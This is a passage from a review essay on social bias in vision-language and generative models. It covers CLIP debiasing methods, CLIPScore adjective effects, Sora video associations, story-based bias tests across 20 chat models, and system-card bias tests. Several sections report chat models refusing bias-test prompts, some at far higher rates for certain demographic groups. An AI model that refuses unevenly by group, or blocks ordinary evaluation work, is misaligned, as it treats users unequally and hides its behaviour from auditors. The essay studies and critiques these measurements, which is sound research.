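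In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model rewrite a search such as "a photo of a doctor" in two versions, one about a male doctor and one about a female doctor. The difference between the two versions' embeddings gives a direction that represents gender, and a formula determines how much of that direction to remove from the embeddings of both pictures and text. Some older methods removed everything the gendered versions had in common with the search, which included part of the meaning of "doctor".

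Both teams report MaxSkew for the top 1,000 pictures. The last column converts it into the typical excess of the most over-represented group, so 78% means the group had 1.78 times its proper share.

| Method and model | Groups compared | MaxSkew before and after | Excess before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Race | 0.575 → 0.150 | 78% → 16% |
| Han and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | Race | 0.698 → 0.351 | 101% → 42% |
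| Lian and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | Gender and skin tone combined | 0.134 → 0.101 | 14% → 11% |
| Lian and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | Gender | 0.203 → 0.118 | 23% → 13% |

The first result is the most impressive, particularly because two older methods made racial skew in ViT-B/16 slightly worse. ViT-B/16's accuracy on ordinary image recognition also rose, from 68.3% to 70.4%. Most of that gain probably came from the larger CLIP model that guided the adjustments, because in a test on gender, a guide the same size as ViT-B/16 raised accuracy only to 68.7%. The ViT-B/32 result is less clear, because MaxSkew halved but NDKL, which covers the whole ranking, rose from 0.213 to 0.281. The method is also slow, taking about 467 milliseconds for a sensitive search, compared with 4.5 for unaltered CLIP.

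Han and colleagues handle one attribute at a time and don't report whether reducing racial skew increased gender skew, so their results don't settle the problem that Hamidieh and colleagues raised. Lian and colleagues address it more directly by testing gender and skin tone together, which none of the earlier methods in their comparison had done. Their method brought a modest improvement but made searches slightly less accurate. The correct picture appeared among the first five results in 81.1% of searches, down from 83.8%.

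Two other methods cover cases that these tests leave out. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports lower skew specifically for captions with adjectives, but only for perceived gender and age. *IndicFairFace* (2026) covers regional groups within India, which most audits treat as one group. One model's average accuracy across 35 unrelated tests fell by only 0.13% after debiasing.

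If removing a direction from an embedding reduces the skew, that is causal evidence that the direction contributed to it. But the experiment doesn't show how the direction got there, and lower skew across a set of captions doesn't guarantee that "exotic" or "honest" now matches every group equally.

### Does CLIP's bias carry over to generative models?

Many generative models contain a CLIP image network, so a biased CLIP might make them biased too. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Global to Local* with ten CLIP models that recognised images about equally well but differed in bias. They joined each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the small network connecting the two, using identical data each time. They then measured bias in the combined models' captions and answers.

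Across 28 comparisons of bias before and after training, no correlation was statistically significant; the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). Ramos and colleagues suggest that training makes every image network's output fit the form the language model requires, which erases the differences between the networks. In support, they found that the average similarity between the ten models' representations of pictures rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it.

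The result is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. More importantly, the test can detect transfer only if the models differ in the strength of their associations, and all ten had learned from LAION data. If each linked Middle Eastern men with terrorism equally strongly and passed on the link in full, the test would still find no correlation.

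The measures also had little to do with adjectives. Some compared accuracy on pictures of women and men, or of lighter- and darker-skinned people, and others tested whether captions or answers varied with the person's demographic group. The study is a good reason not to predict a chatbot's bias from its CLIP network's score, but it doesn't show that the network contributes nothing to that bias.

A CLIP model can have different biases in different kinds of pictures. Among 29 models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

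### Adjectives in caption scores

CLIP's associations transfer more directly when a system uses its match scores unchanged. CLIPScore, for example, is a common measure of caption quality based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and its caption. Developers use such measures to compare captioning systems and sometimes to train them.

In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed one adjective in a caption while keeping the picture the same. Compared with a neutral wording, "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%. "Cheap" raised the score by about 2%, and "expensive" lowered it by about 6%. The price words described objects such as cars, not people, so those results don't show whether CLIP links a racial group with poverty.

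Only the adjective changed, so it must have caused the change in score. It is less certain why "African" has this effect. The researchers found that words with more negative positions in CLIP's text embeddings tended to lower scores more, with a correlation of about 0.7. They argue that the lower scores aren't simply a penalty for details the image doesn't show, since a picture of a bed supports "American bed" no better than "African bed". But if most of the photographs came from America and Europe, "American" would be the better guess, which could explain some of the gap.

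The effect also appeared in captions written by people, where those containing "African" scored about 5% lower than otherwise matching captions containing "American" or "European". When two captioning systems differed by only 0.7% on average, changing cultural adjectives reversed their ranking on about 16% of pictures. Moving an object to another part of the picture reversed it on about 36%, so CLIPScore is unreliable for close comparisons in general. The researchers' proposed correction reduced the average effect of cultural adjectives from 3.4% to 2.2%. Without a correction, training a captioning model to maximise CLIPScore would reward it for avoiding the word "African" even where the word is accurate.

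### Associations in Sora's videos

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, looked for similar associations in OpenAI's video generator. They made 30 videos for each demographic group, 30 from pleasant words such as "love" and "friend", and 30 from unpleasant words such as "filth" and "murder". They turned the frames into CLIP embeddings and applied a video version of WEAT.

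Videos of European Americans were closer to the pleasant videos than videos of African Americans were, with an effect size of 1.13. Videos of women were also closer to the pleasant videos than videos of men were (1.07). When the groups were split by both race and gender, the racial gap was 1.41 among men but only 0.24 among women, which was not significant. Videos of African American women were closer to the pleasant videos than videos of European American men were (1.35).

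For 17 occupations, the gender associations in Sora's videos correlated with the share of men in each job (0.93), and the racial associations with the share of White workers (0.83). Sora may have learned these associations from pictures of real workplaces, or from films and advertisements that exaggerate the same differences. OpenAI hasn't released the training data, so outside researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

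CLIP also complicates the results, because it is the measuring instrument and has known biases of its own. Sun and colleagues compared the method with human judgments, which agreed on the direction of the significant associations for occupations and awards. But for each of three male-associated jobs, including doctor, human judges saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, while the test found only small or medium associations with men. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to work clothes, which also affect the embeddings. The test's effect sizes therefore don't measure how many men or women appear in the videos.

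Adding an instruction to avoid bias shifted the results towards women and Black people, even where they were already over-represented. This weakened the link between engineers and men, but it skewed videos of nurses even further towards women. Videos of janitors and postal workers, which had leaned slightly towards White people, now leaned towards Black people.

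## Commercial chat models that decline to judge people

Many bias tests ask a model to judge a stranger from a photograph, and current chat models often decline. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 300 prompts from each of four older tests and counted the unusable answers. The tests included Fraser and Kiritchenko's PAIRS and SBBench, which shows several people and asks questions such as "Who is more intelligent?"

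| Share of prompts refused | SBBench | ModScan | VLA-gender | PAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 49% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 98% | 98% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open) | 90% | 94% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemma3-27B (open) | 80% | 61% | 86% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 80% | 63% | 71% | 61% |

The problem isn't limited to commercial models. Averaged over the four tests, Qwen2.5-VL refused more often than GPT-5 (77% against 70%).

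Hirota and colleagues counted "unsure" as a refusal because it gives researchers nothing to compare between groups. By Fraser and Kiritchenko's standard, "unsure" is often the right answer, so a high refusal rate can be good behaviour even though it ruins the test. The rate also depends on how the question is asked. Chen and colleagues asked how society would judge people, required a one-letter reply, and had to discard only 19% of their comparisons.

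### What refusals do to a bias score

The answers that remain after refusals aren't a random sample. Suppose a model without safety training would call 60 of 100 White people and 40 of 100 Black people intelligent, and the rest unintelligent. Safety training then teaches it to decline some of the insulting answers, especially those about Black people.

| Invented answers per 100 photographs | White | Black |
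|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent" | 60 | 40 |
| "Unintelligent" | 30 | 10 |
| Declines | 10 | 50 |
| Share of "intelligent" among the answers given | 67% | 80% |
| Average score, counting a refusal as 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A researcher who drops the refusals finds a bias in favour of Black people, while one who counts them as neutral finds no bias. Neither finds the original association, which favours White people, or reports that the model declines five times as often for one group as for the other.

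Something similar happens in text-only models. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room. Llama 3.1 refused to answer 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. Auditors often discard such refusals before scoring. When Kashif and colleagues included them, a word list for detecting bias counted them as unbiased text, which made North Koreans look better treated and shrank the gap between the nationalities from a ratio of 2.16 to 1.95.

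In a second set of questions, a search for refusals missed 20 of Llama's because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Including them raised the ratio of refusals between the nationalities from 1.15 to 1.76. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers.

Models can also refuse questions about pictures more often for some groups than for others. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including the commercial GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Refusal rates can also depend on the persona named in the prompt. In *Refusal as Silence* (2024), GPT-4V declined to classify the gender of people in photographs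 40% of the time with a Black transgender persona and 25% with a Hispanic non-binary one.

A single run may not be enough to measure refusal rates. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that GPT sometimes refused and sometimes completed the same request to transform the same picture. Gemini refused less often and was more consistent.

### Attaching a photograph to an unrelated task

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by not asking about the person in the picture. They send a FairFace photograph with the message "I've attached my photo", then ask for something unrelated, such as a short story about an imaginary person. None of the five models in their refusal test declined. They then check whether the stories differ with the apparent race or gender of the user.

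The prompt requires each story to state the character's job, gender, race, age, wealth, education, field of study, family situation and personality. Each model wrote 500 stories per group, and the language model Qwen3-32B extracted these details. The researchers matched the photographs of men and women on race and age, and did the equivalent for the comparisons by race.

The bias score is based on total variation distance, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a word such as "engineer", let *Pₐ* be the share of its uses that occur in stories for group *a*. With *k* groups of equal size, each share should be 1/*k*. The score is

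$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|P_a-\frac{1}{k}\right|}{1-\frac{1}{k}}$$

The score is 0 if the groups share the word equally and 100 if one group has every use of it. Suppose a model uses the word "engineer" 40 times, 30 for men and 10 for women. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, each 0.25 away from one half. Half the sum of these gaps is 0.25, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.5, or a score of 50.

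Suppose there are seven racial groups, and White users get 10 of 40 lawyers while every other group gets 5. The White share is 0.25, which is 0.107 above one seventh, and each of the other six shares is 0.125, which is 0.018 below it. Half the sum of these gaps is 0.107. Dividing that by 6/7 gives 0.125, or a score of 12.5, even though White users got twice as many lawyers as any other group.

Hirota and colleagues average the scores of all the words in a category, then average the results for five categories: job, field of study, personality, education and family. They leave wealth out of the published scores, although every story had to mention it. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model makes characters rich for some users and poor for others, which is the most direct test of status words. The only evidence on wealth is one example, in which GPT-4o wrote a middle-class character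 for a White user and a poor one for a Black user.

### Scores for 20 models

Hirota and colleagues tested 16 open and 4 commercial models. The table gives all the commercial models and three of the open ones.

| Model | Gender, all categories | Gender, personality | Race, all categories | Race, personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 19.99 | 16.80 | 20.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 | 15.97 | 19.50 | 17.87 |
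| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.57 | 22.17 | 17.67 | 19.09 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 26.78 | 21.19 | 21.75 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.41 | 26.37 | 27.84 | 24.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | 42.66 | 49.98 | 24.97 | 24.91 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 48.00 | 26.49 | 24.51 |

GPT-5 had the lowest racial score of the 20 models and InternVL3.5-38B the highest. Gender scores varied much more and were mostly lower for commercial models. GPT-5's highest gender score was in the personality category, slightly above its score for jobs (18.87), and its highest racial score was for jobs (25.05).

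The scores don't show which words described which group. In GPT-4o's stories, characters were more often "curious" for female users and "thoughtful" for male users. Both words are compliments about personality, so this difference has little to do with whether a group is described by looks or by personality. Hirota and colleagues don't list the personality words that differed by race. The prompt also didn't ask for the character's looks, so the test can't show whether appearance words replace personality words for any group.

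The job examples follow more familiar stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote about a mechanic for a male user and a nurse for a female user. It also wrote about health workers more often for Black users and lawyers more often for White users.

### How much of the score is chance?

As with MaxToxicity, a model that ignored the photograph would still score above 0. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that random variation inflates several common measures of group differences, including the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the groups from their mean. Random errors in either direction count as positive distances, so they don't cancel out. Total variation distance is the same quantity multiplied by a constant, so the proof applies to it too.

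Hirota and colleagues do not report the score expected by chance, a significance test, or a minimum number of uses for a word. If a model ignores the photograph, its expected score depends heavily on how often it uses the word.

| Total uses of the word | Two genders | Seven racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 37 |
| 100 | 8 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

A word that occurs once always gets the maximum score, and it counts as much in the average as a word that occurs 1,000 times. If 90% of the personality words occurred 100 times each and 10% occurred once, chance alone would produce a racial score of about 20. GPT-5's racial score for personality words was 20.77. The real word counts aren't published, so nobody can tell from the paper how much of that score is bias.

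Chance is a less likely explanation for the highest gender scores. InternVL3.5-14B's gender score is almost twice its racial score. Gender scores are based on 1,000 stories and racial scores on 3,500, so chance should make the gender scores somewhat higher, but probably not by this much. The jobs that differ by gender also tend to follow familiar stereotypes, while random differences would go against those stereotypes as often as they followed them.

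Chance also complicates comparisons between models, because a model with a more varied vocabulary uses more rare words and so scores higher. Among the open models, racial scores for stories rose with model size (a correlation of 0.72). Larger models might be more biased, or they might just write about more kinds of jobs. A permutation test on the photographs' group labels would help settle this without generating new stories.

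The same problem affects the finding that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended. Hirota and colleagues also asked models to explain 120 college-level terms, such as "eigenvalue", and to answer exam questions. The average scores were 27.23 for stories, 4.67 for explanations and 1.48 for exams. Stories contain many rare words, whereas each explanation is only judged more or less technical than another, so chance alone would produce a higher score for stories.

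For explanations, GPT-5 scored 3.59 by gender and 4.61 by race. The low published figures suggest that the researchers pooled all the comparisons in a subject. If so, chance would give about 2 for gender and 3 for race, so the evidence of a difference is fairly weak. Some of the paper's percentages are also hard to reconcile with its scores. Hirota and colleagues write that White users got more technical explanations than Southeast Asian users, by 27.1% to 6.8%. A 27.1% share of the wins in any subject would give a score of at least 15, but the highest score by race for any model and subject is 8.12.

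### Is a different story a biased one?

Hirota and colleagues argue that any systematic difference is bias, because a face does not show what the user knows or is interested in. By their argument, a model that adapts a character's job or an explanation's difficulty to the user's face must be guessing from race or gender, which is stereotyping. They base this on counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They make an exception for the character's gender and race, which a model may match to the user's.

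Because of that exception, a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model has stereotyped the user. Suppose that a model gives 90% of its characters the user's gender, and makes 10% of its female characters and 1% of its male characters nurses. Stories for women will then contain a nurse 9.1% of the time and stories for men 1.9%, which gives a score of 65. The photograph affected only the character's gender, which the researchers allow. The model stereotypes fictional women, but it may not have assumed anything about the user. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender and race would separate stereotypes about characters from assumptions about the user, but the published scores aren't calculated that way.

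Expression and clothing may also differ between the groups, as in other tests with FairFace. Someone who attaches a photograph before asking for a story might want a character who resembles them, although the prompt asks for an imaginary person.

The argument for calling the difference bias is much stronger for explanations than for fiction. If a woman asks what an eigenvalue is and gets a less technical answer than a man would, nothing in her photograph justifies the difference. The harm in fiction is harder to find in any single story and depends on the pattern across many.

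The method also changes the question from how a model describes a stranger who looks Black or female, which the older tests measure, to how it treats a user who does. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other. Even within this method, scores for stories, explanations and exams were almost unrelated across the 20 models, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

Results from photographs may not match results from other clues to a user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested text-only models with clues such as a user's name and an explicit statement of race and gender, and the conclusions about bias depended on the clue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found few differences between groups in its only open-ended task, the opposite of what Hirota and colleagues found with photographs.

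### OpenAI's own tests

Developers publish safety tests of new models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains one test of bias, which uses names instead of photographs. A user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates whether the answers differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI divides the result by 10 to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

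This test resembles the method of Hirota and colleagues, since the request has nothing to do with the user's gender. But it doesn't cover race, and it can't detect a model's reaction to a face. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card lists the same test.

The image tests in the GPT-5.6 card cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. They measure whether the model gives an unsafe answer to a forbidden request, so a model could pass them all and still describe one group as honest and another as exotic. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same kind of test.

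### Models newer than GPT-5

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B. It used an image generator with ten sliders that each changed one aspect of a face, such as glasses or a smile. Each round showed the model two faces that differed on one slider, and the model chose the one that better fit a word such as "trustworthy". The next round started from the chosen face and changed another slider.

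After many rounds, the faces drift towards those the model associates with trustworthiness. Cherep and colleagues ran 10 series of 2,000 rounds for each model and word, and reported each slider's median position on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with no preference would give a median of 0.5.

The strongest associations were with glasses and smiling, not with race or gender. Glasses went with "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and smiling with "fun" and "trustworthy". But all four models put the slider labelled "East Asian" below 0.5 for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". Gemini's median for "attractive" was 0.16. This is a disadvantage in both looks and character, so it doesn't fit a trade-off between them.

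The results for the femininity slider come closer to a stereotype. Three of the four models put it above 0.5 for "attractive", and all four put it slightly below for "intelligent". But three also put it above 0.5 for "trustworthy", and all four put it below for "criminal", so feminine faces did worse on only one of the three character words, "intelligent".

The result for "intelligent" is surprising, because OpenCLIP linked "smart" with East Asian faces and the open generative models called young Asians "studious". The slider may be part of the reason. Software named the sliders after the changes they seemed to make, and one of them combines masculinity with a receding hairline. Three of the models put the "East Asian" slider well above 0.5 for "youthful". If moving it makes a face look younger as well as more East Asian, age could explain some of the lower positions for "intelligent" and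 "hardworking", though less obviously for "attractive". Cherep and colleagues describe these associations as candidates for further study and haven't tested whether the associations affect what the models write about real people. Their tests predate GPT-6 Astra.
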